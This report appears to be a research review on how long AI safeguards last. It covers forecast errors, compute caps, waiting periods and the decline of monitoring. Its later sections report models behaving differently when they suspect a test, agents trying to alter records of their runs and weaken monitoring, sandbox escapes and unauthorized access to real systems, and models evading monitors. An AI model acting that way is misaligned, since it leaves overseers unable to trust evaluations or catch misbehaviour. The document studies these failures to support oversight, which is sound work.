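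Expert judgment fills the remaining gaps, including most of the settings in these models. Experts can consider factors that are hard to measure, but their recent record on AI is poor.

### Why the estimates may be too long

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

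Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected models to have a three-hour time horizon, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

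Todd attributes the misses to two mistakes, either of which would make a safeguard seem likely to last longer than it will. Progress sped up in 2024 and the new trend continued, but Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged benchmark scores, on which a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Not every forecast is too slow. Todd's revenue forecast may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. Still, the abilities that people underestimated, such as mathematics and long computer tasks, seem more relevant to defeating a monitor than economic growth is. A planner who relies on expert judgment should probably shorten the resulting lifetime estimates.

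METR's other warning concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published this measure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A safeguard that worked until loss had fallen by another 0.05 would last 27 months at the old pace and less than four at the new one.

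The new pace may not continue. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the recent pace reflects catching up, and extrapolating from it would underestimate how long safeguards last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

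Other measures show a smaller acceleration or none. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for an index of Anthropic's models and notes that METR is uncertain about the cause. Two broader capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR tentatively attributes this discrepancy to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

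Pretraining loss can also make a safeguard look much safer than it is, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback on their attempts at tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so an estimate based on loss alone would have suggested that a safeguard had barely aged in that time.

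### Expiry dates and review triggers

Because these estimates are so uncertain, it helps to set a date in advance after which they will no longer be trusted. A natural place for this expiry date is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The date should come well before the safeguard is expected to fail. With a constant 5% monthly failure rate, a safeguard lasts 20 months on average, but the chance that it still works drops below 90% after just over two months, so anyone who wants 90% confidence needs fresh evidence by then.

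*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends that an AI governance document state which events end its validity, how long it lasts if none of them occurs, and who must start the review. It finds that no current AI governance instrument does all three. The aviation standard DO-330 offers a model for such rules. Under it, approval lapses by default, and the applicant has to show that it still holds.

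The same issue came up when outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) advises reviewers to ask how long a safety case is valid and why. An argument that a model lacks certain abilities is especially likely to expire, because developers are actively building some of those abilities. For instance, a model that understands its own situation is a better product, but it is also better equipped to scheme. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what observed behavior would invalidate it.

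Google DeepMind's safety framework already has some of these features. The company promises to update it at least once a year and says it may test more often if rapid progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the framework for mentioning updates to safeguards without clearly committing to measure whether they work. A year is also a long time between reviews when time horizons double every 3.5 months, or grow about tenfold a year. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes renewing the safety case with every system update and keeping safety indicators within limits set in advance.

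Triggers can't detect a failure that leaves the indicators unchanged, so a safety case also needs a fixed expiry date. For the same reason, passing a review should require new tests of the safeguard, not just no recorded problems since the last review.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a rule that depends less on predicting how long safeguards will last. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. The choice of measurements would matter because a limit on loss alone would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to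 train.

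## How much delay do compute caps and waiting periods buy?

Compute caps and waiting periods can make other safeguards last longer by delaying the point at which AI systems become capable enough for those safeguards to fail. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to capability research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. A waiting period bars the company from using a new model for AI research for a set time. Under either rule, the company can still sell AI services.

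Compute caps and waiting periods restrict different inputs to research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes researchers, human or AI, as coming up with ideas and writing the code to test them, while chips run the tests, so each input limits how useful the other can be. A cap takes away chips, while a waiting period makes the company use its previous AI researcher for a while instead of its best one.

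Nearly all the estimates of delay come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, whose settings rest heavily on judgment. When two estimates agree, that mostly shows that two groups ran the same model. The project's forecasters also think there is little time left to set up compute caps and waiting periods. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development.

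### Why a tenfold cut slows progress only sixfold

In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, cutting a company's research computing power by 90% slows its progress by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Research computing power here means the chips that run the company's experiments, its AI researchers and its frontier training runs. Six months of progress would then take about three years, or between 21 months and four years across the interval. This slowdown is relative to a company that keeps its chips but stops adding new ones. It would be larger relative to a company that keeps buying chips.

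To see why the answer isn't tenfold, one has to follow capability and software separately. The model measures capability by effective training compute, C. This is all the computation the company has ever put into training, with each operation weighted by how efficient the software was when the company ran it. Write P for the number of training operations per year and σ for the efficiency of the software. Capability then grows at the rate

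$$g = \frac{P\sigma}{C}$$

Software efficiency σ grows at the rate R/σ^β, where R is research effort and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, a company whose software is twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to get the same percentage improvement.

On the day of the cut, P falls to a tenth. C and σ stay the same, because the company keeps its trained models and its algorithms, so capability growth also falls to a tenth. Research effort falls by less, since a company with fewer chips can drop its least promising experiments first. If effort varies with the square root of computing power, it falls by a factor f of √10, or 3.16. Software then improves faster than capability grows, so each remaining training operation adds more to capability, and capability growth recovers until the two rates are equal.

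Now compare this company with an identical one that kept its chips, at the moment when each reaches the same capability. Let N be the slowdown. The company with the cut has a tenth of the training operations but grows only N times more slowly, so its software must be 10/N times as efficient. (It has had longer to improve it.) Better software is harder to improve further, by a factor of (10/N)^β, and this comes on top of the lost research effort. So

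$$N = f\left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \left(f \times 10^{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

With f = 3.16 and β = 1, N is 5.6, and the company's software is 1.8 times as efficient as its twin's. If ideas never got harder to find, β would be zero and the slowdown would be 3.16. If they got harder extremely fast, the company could not make up for lost training with better software, and N would approach 10.

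The simulations give results close to this formula's. With median settings, N ranges from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable AI is at the time of the cut, and a cut two years before the Automated Coder gives a median of about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. Another important setting, how strongly software progress responds to computing power for experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

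Earlier takeoff models can underestimate how much a cut in chips slows AI development, because they multiply all past training computation by today's software efficiency, as if a new algorithm improved AI systems that finished training years ago. The modified version avoids that mistake, but it treats AI development as one endless training run. Real companies sometimes have to train a model from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger than this version predicts.

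The slowdown could also be larger because of AI labor. The sixfold figure is based on the assumption that research effort during takeoff depends almost entirely on experiments. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI systems do nearly all the labor and run on the same chips, a tenfold cut in compute reduces both inputs tenfold, so f becomes 10 and the slowdown is tenfold.

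### A 15% cap

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a cap of 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

In their example of how a company divides its computing power today, about 66% goes to capability research, including a small amount of customer traffic that the company trains on. Capping that share at 15% would cut it by a factor of 4.4. Replacing 10 with 4.4 in the formula, and keeping the square-root rule for research effort, gives a slowdown of about 3.0.

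That threefold slowdown would apply if the company stopped adding chips. But the cap limits only research's share of computing power, and the total keeps growing. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's takeoff scenario, 15% of the new total equals 66% of the old one after about 13 months. From then on, the company's research computing power stays about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap, which may be why even a permanent cap adds only about a year of delay. If computing power doubled once a year instead, the lag would be about 26 months. The cap therefore causes a longer delay when chips are scarce and computing power grows more slowly.

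All of this depends on the 66% figure, which is illustrative rather than measured. A company that already uses most of its chips to serve customers would lose less to the cap. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to put a more durable policy in place.

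A version from August sets minimums instead of a cap. Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. They assumed that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% spent on capability research. Going from 66% to an effective 10% would put a company about 16 months behind on research computing power, assuming the same six-month doubling time.

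### Waiting periods and a delayed training run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. His preferred speed limit is a waiting period for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency would have discretion to lengthen it substantially.

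Anthropic also took two steps on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will keep each model that advances the frontier out of capability research for the first 14 days after training, and that this period could grow. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that the company also moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could work on security first.

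Estimates of what these steps would achieve followed within two days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's latest takeoff model, run through to superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Net delay | Source |
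|---|---|---|---|
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
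| 14-day waiting period | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the 60–90-day rule, he also assumes that it takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A rule that covers only significantly better models would let a company improve its AI researcher in many small steps without triggering the waiting period.

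### Why research carries on during the wait

A waiting period doesn't stop research, because the company can keep using its existing models. How much time it loses depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose each new model doubles the pace of research, and building the first one takes eight months. The table shows when the company finishes each model.

| Model | No waiting period | Two-month waiting period | Delay |
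|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |

Each two-month wait delays the company by one month, because the older model does half as much work in that time as the new one would have done. These delays add up from model to model, so the estimates are larger for later milestones. The company has gone through fewer waits by the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone than it will have by superintelligence, and AI systems have contributed less to the research.

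If each new model raised the pace by only 10%, a two-month wait would delay progress by less than six days. A waiting period therefore causes little delay while AI progress is gradual and much more in a fast takeoff, when a two-month-old model is badly out of date. Lifland and colleagues see this as an advantage. People who doubt that a fast takeoff is coming can accept the rule because it will cause very little delay if they are right.

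In his first essay on pacing, Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not add that much time, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind. In their results, a day of waiting gives 2.6 days of delay under a 14-day rule and 2.1 days under a 60-day rule. If the return stayed at 2.1 days, a year's delay would take a waiting period of nearly six months, and longer if the return keeps falling. The nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August is closer to what Amodei's stated goal requires.

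The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher about the 14-day commitment. In a reply to Amodei's first essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be suggesting slowing to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now puts the proposed speed at 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic will produce six more generations of models once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 12 weeks of delay, if research stopped completely during each one, or six weeks if older models kept research going at half speed.

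Delaying the training run by six weeks gains even less time, two or three days, for a related reason. Anthropic's researchers keep finding better algorithms during the wait, and the run uses them when it starts. The resulting AI is later but better than planned, so the company is soon almost back where it would have been. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. But Anthropic said it wanted time to work on security before the run began, and all six weeks count toward that.

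### What happens when a limit ends

The estimates for caps and waiting periods assume that the rule stays in force. If it ends, the company may catch up and erase part of the delay. Researchers call this potential to catch up an overhang, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines as the extent to which leading AI companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. In a compute overhang, they could do so by training on many more chips. AI Impacts argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold: the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and progress can largely return to where it would have been.

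A compute cap can easily meet the first condition, because the capped chips serve customers in the meantime and the company can move them back to research the day the cap ends. In Larsen and Dean's example, that gives capability research 4.4 times as much computing power. The second condition holds only in part, since the company still has to run the experiments that the cap prevented. In Gan's scenario, where a company pauses for a year while its computing power keeps doubling, the net delay is 5.2 months.

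Ending a waiting period has a smaller effect than ending a compute cap because the company has no idle chips to start using. It can switch to the newer models it has already trained, but under a 60-day rule these are at most 60 days ahead of the ones it was using.

Pausing only training runs leaves a different kind of overhang, a stock of improved algorithms that no model has used yet. Lifland (2026) calls this a software overhang in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. When training resumes, these algorithms can produce a sudden jump in capability. Someone may also steal them during the pause, which could help a rival that isn't pausing. Lifland concludes that pacing works much better if it slows software research as well as training.

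Catching up also shortens the later stages, as it does in Gan's scenario. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that ends before a critical period begins may add no time to that period, and may even shorten it. It recommends controls that governments can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a controlled rate or a tax on research computing power. Its own design combines a fixed limit on total research computing power with a progressive tax below that limit, and adds a ceiling on individual training runs to guard against evasion. Under a cap that rises gradually, a company can't suddenly start using all its chips on a single day.

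### If software progress cannot feed on itself

A paper from 2025 arrives at much longer delays without any takeoff at all. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to METR's time horizons if companies' computing power stopped growing so fast. They assume that algorithms improve only through experiments, so that neither human nor AI labor limits progress. This rules out a takeoff in which AI researchers speed up software on their own. In the long run, the time horizon Y then grows in proportion to research and training compute K:

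$$\frac{\dot Y}{Y} = c\,\frac{\dot K}{K}$$

where c is a constant. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for every family. A shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute, but the line seemed to flatten at the top. They don't consider these results decisive.

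They then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which computing power grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. In that scenario, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do them with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than extending the trend would suggest. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

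Delays of four to seven years are much longer than the one year that a 15% cap would buy, mostly because the restrictions differ. Whitfill and colleagues study computing power that grows more slowly for good, whereas a cap on a share cuts the level once and lets growth continue. Under their assumptions, a 4.4-fold cut eventually puts a company about 13 months behind if computing power doubles every six months. The delay builds up gradually because the company keeps the algorithms it has already found. So the estimate of roughly a year doesn't depend much on whether AI speeds up its own development. A fixed limit on total research computing power, like the one in *How should you slow down AI progress*, would be closer to the case Whitfill and colleagues studied and could buy years.

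The estimated delay from a waiting period depends heavily on whether we assume labor is an input to research. If it isn't, it makes no difference which AI model does the research, and a waiting period causes no delay.

By late 2026 that assumption looks doubtful, at least for the leading companies. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high, because a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Allowing for that brings AI's share below 50%. Even at the lower figure, AI labor plays a role, which should be largest during the takeoff period, when delay is most needed.

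### Checking what companies do with their chips

None of these rules works if a company can break it unnoticed, so Larsen and Dean begin with disclosure. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, user, model, and data. It would use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. It would also convert hours on different kinds of chips into a common unit. The results would go to an outside auditor and then to the public.

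In the web edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) imagine such a report every two weeks. It would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research. They want it to go through a channel where false statements are punished, such as the company's financial disclosures.

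Separating safety research from capability research is difficult because much research makes AI both safer and more capable. The definition of capability research includes anything that improves capability at all, even if it also helps with safety. This makes cheating harder, but it also means that a tight cap can block some of the safety research it is supposed to make time for.

They concede that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a much stronger reason to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure, but nobody has tried this at a frontier company. If the 6% refers to a company's total computing power, a company that reports using 15% could be using 21%. The formula would then give a slowdown of about 2.4 instead of 3.0, which is a real loss but preserves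 most of the cap's effect. The worst risks are probably those the error rate doesn't capture, such as chips the auditor doesn't know about or executives who lie.

Lifland argues that checking a waiting period takes the same accounting as checking a compute cap, even though a waiting period concerns a handful of models and not every job on every chip. An auditor has to make sure that no hidden chips are running the restricted model and that no outside firm is using it for research that then reaches the company. The company could also get around the rule by using a rival's newest public model for its own research.

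### Caps, waiting periods or limits tied to risk

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) tentatively concludes that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, while a waiting period has a small effect at first that grows as AI takes over more of the research. A waiting period also delays the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals, which a cap does only indirectly. Leaving politics aside, elifland and romeo would combine the two. Otherwise, they would push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

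They also discuss a freeze, which bars companies from using models above a fixed level of capability for AI research. Unlike the limit under a waiting period, this one doesn't rise over time, so the models doing AI research stop improving until someone raises it.

The choice between restricting research chips and going back to an older model depends on how much of today's acceleration comes from chips. Under the equation that Tadepalli uses, a 4.4-fold cut in research chips roughly halves the pace of software progress, even if labor is unchanged. Going back to an older model that makes research labor two thirds as productive slows software progress by only a fifth. Tadepalli therefore favors rules that restrict research computing power. Going back to an older model would slow progress more than the chip cut in a takeoff so fast that the older model made research labor, say, a tenth as productive.

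Amodei, by contrast, sees more promise in blocking the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds when safety and security haven't kept up. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger also prefers blocking a company's internal use of models to moving its chips elsewhere, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. These limits are attractive because they slow a company only when the danger warrants it. A constant cap causes most of its delay at fairly low levels of capability, whereas a limit tied to risk could save the delay for the most dangerous levels.

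Nobody can say in advance how many months a risk limit would buy, because that depends on what the assessors find. They could find that a model is safe and allow full speed, which would be the right outcome if they were correct. Lifland and colleagues called a risk limit the ideal regime in August, but listed reasons to worry about it. It needs competent assessors, and companies would constantly press them to report low risk. A hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a cap that applies equally to all. And having to keep next month's risk low gives companies little reason to invest in research that would only help years later.

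By December, Lifland was arguing that this is not the right way to pace AI now. He recommended compute caps and longer waiting periods instead, along with an international agreement to slow down. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries more that governments will have no good option ready. He expects them to try pacing in the near future, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. Some of that preparation would be useful whichever rule they choose. Even under a limit tied to risk, a company that fails its assessment must stop something, such as a training run, and an auditor can confirm that it has stopped only by knowing what all of the company's chips are doing.

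## How long do monitoring and control hold as models improve?

Compute caps and waiting periods delay when models reach the capability levels at which monitoring and control stop working, so planners need to know how close those levels are. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) provides the newest evidence that monitoring is getting harder, based on tests of frontier models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

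AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Why capability matters more than time

A monitor becomes less useful when a new model can do something the old one couldn't, such as plan a long task without writing the plan down. If a company kept the same model, monitor and tasks for five years, the monitor would probably catch about as much in the last year as in the first.

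*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, also measures time by AI capability rather than by date. It identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and gives judgment-based estimates of how likely the main ones are before AI fully automates AI research. In the report, "likely" means a 55–75% chance.

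Capability is only a rough guide to how long a safeguard will last, because developers' choices also matter. Training a model to reason in fewer words can make its reasoning less informative without making the model more capable. A latent reasoning architecture, in which a model thinks in its internal state instead of in text, would leave no reasoning to read. The experts disagreed about whether such architectures will take over. If they do, a safeguard that seemed likely to last another two years could stop working with the next release.

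AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that existing techniques largely work well for now. They work because today's models write out their reasoning, have limited ability to behave differently in tests, and mostly do work that their overseers can still judge.

### Readable reasoning

Most frontier models write a chain of thought, step-by-step text produced before they answer or act. Hard problems take more steps than a model can do internally, so it uses the text to hold intermediate results. The text is in ordinary language, so a monitor can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Earlier that year, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that the ability to monitor models this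 way might be fragile, and that some misbehavior would go unnoticed even while it lasted.

A model's written reasoning is informative only if the model needs to write its plans down and can't easily choose what to leave out. Researchers test these two conditions separately.

AISI tested how much models can do without writing by giving them mathematics problems and allowing no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before managed problems that would take about six minutes. That nearly sevenfold increase is large, but it doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra could hide 40 minutes' worth of scheming, because planning a harmful action takes different skills from solving an equation.

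To test what a model can leave out of its reasoning, researchers give it a problem to solve and a rule to follow as it reasons, such as thinking about genetics without using the word "chromosome". *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a study from earlier in 2026, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules in its reasoning only 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% in its final outputs. OpenAI, which collaborated on the study, judged at the time that the ability to control reasoning in this way, called controllability, was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring.

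By November OpenAI was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing out their steps if their base model predicts text better, and after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, which is a model's ability to control what its written reasoning says. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

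The two studies differ on the effect of reinforcement learning. The earlier one found that more of it made reasoning less controllable. Perhaps the effect depends on what the training rewards. If so, the trend in past models is a poor guide to how controllable the next model's reasoning will be.

The finding about text prediction is more worrying, because pretraining trains models to predict text. A developer can drop a training step that damages readable reasoning, but is unlikely to give up better pretraining. If the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss continues, models' ability to reason without writing may also develop faster, though how much faster is unclear.

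AISI's own tests also show controllability rising. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use without being told to.

凤凰网科技 also collects the developers' own reports. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Some of OpenAI's agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning was still transparent, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. This is encouraging, but cases with transparent reasoning are also the easiest to discover.

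Monitoring of written reasoning will therefore probably fail gradually, unless latent reasoning replaces the written kind. Models would stop writing out plans that take little thought before they stopped writing out long, complicated ones.

### Behavior in tests and in use

Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. The count is a good prediction only if the model would behave the same way after release.

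cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines how Anthropic measured this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

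Reading the chain of thought isn't enough to detect this. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it. That measure differs from the one behind the 43%, so the two figures don't show a trend. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

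A simple calculation gives a sense of how far awareness could distort a test. Suppose it changes the model's behavior in a fraction a of tests, and that in those tests the model never misbehaves. If testers observe misbehavior in a fraction m of all tests, the rate when the model is unaware is

$$u = \frac{m}{1-a}$$

If *a* is 43%, an observed rate of 1% would mean a true rate of about 1.8%. If *a* is 32%, as for Opus 5, the true rate would be about 1.5%, so the rise in *a* between the two models adds little error. If *a* is 96%, as for Mythos 5.2, the true rate could be 25%. But a model that considers whether it is in a test may still behave as it would have anyway, so the real distortion for Mythos 5.2 is probably much smaller.

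The calculation also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognize any test. If the most dangerous scenarios are also the most contrived, the model may recognize those more often, and the tests would then reveal least about how it behaves in dangerous situations.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would avoid in ordinary use, so its test results would exaggerate the danger. cheema mainly criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of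 the effect on Mythos 5.2.

### Better behavior, weaker evidence

Anthropic nevertheless rated the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 as "low" in November. It had rated such risks "very low" until the summer, when it raised the rating to "low" because the incidents during security tests had made the company less certain.

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's controlled tests, Mythos 5.2 was less inclined than earlier models to break out of sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run AI agents. In an AISI simulation that measured ability instead of inclination, the monitor saw only the models' actions, and recent models escaped its notice more often than earlier ones had. A model can become less willing to misbehave and also better at doing so unnoticed, so the two results are compatible.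 But inclination is harder to test in a model that recognizes tests, so some of the apparent improvement may not carry over to real use.

The argument behind the rating depends on the properties that are weakening. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists are that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, that they might change suddenly with scale, and that models might be aware of tests more often than it appears. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the "low" rating but complains that such decisions are still "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little, and then the company decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold.

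A low rating can thus be correct but less certain than the same rating a year earlier. The likely harm from the current model may have fallen, while planners may find it harder to estimate how much longer the safeguard will last.

### Overseers who can judge the work

Monitoring also requires a person or AI system that can tell good work from bad. This gets harder as models take on longer and more specialized tasks. The evidence on this is mostly opinion. In a personal note accompanying *Loss of Oversight*, Jordan Taylor writes that the dominant problem includes work becoming harder for humans to understand or oversee, along with models' growing awareness of their situation and ability to subvert oversight. No published series of tests seems to measure how quickly reviewers are falling behind.

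Anthropic's search for security incidents gives some idea of the scale of the task. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, it discovered a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out. A person working full time would need more than 75 years to read those 9.2 million at one minute each.

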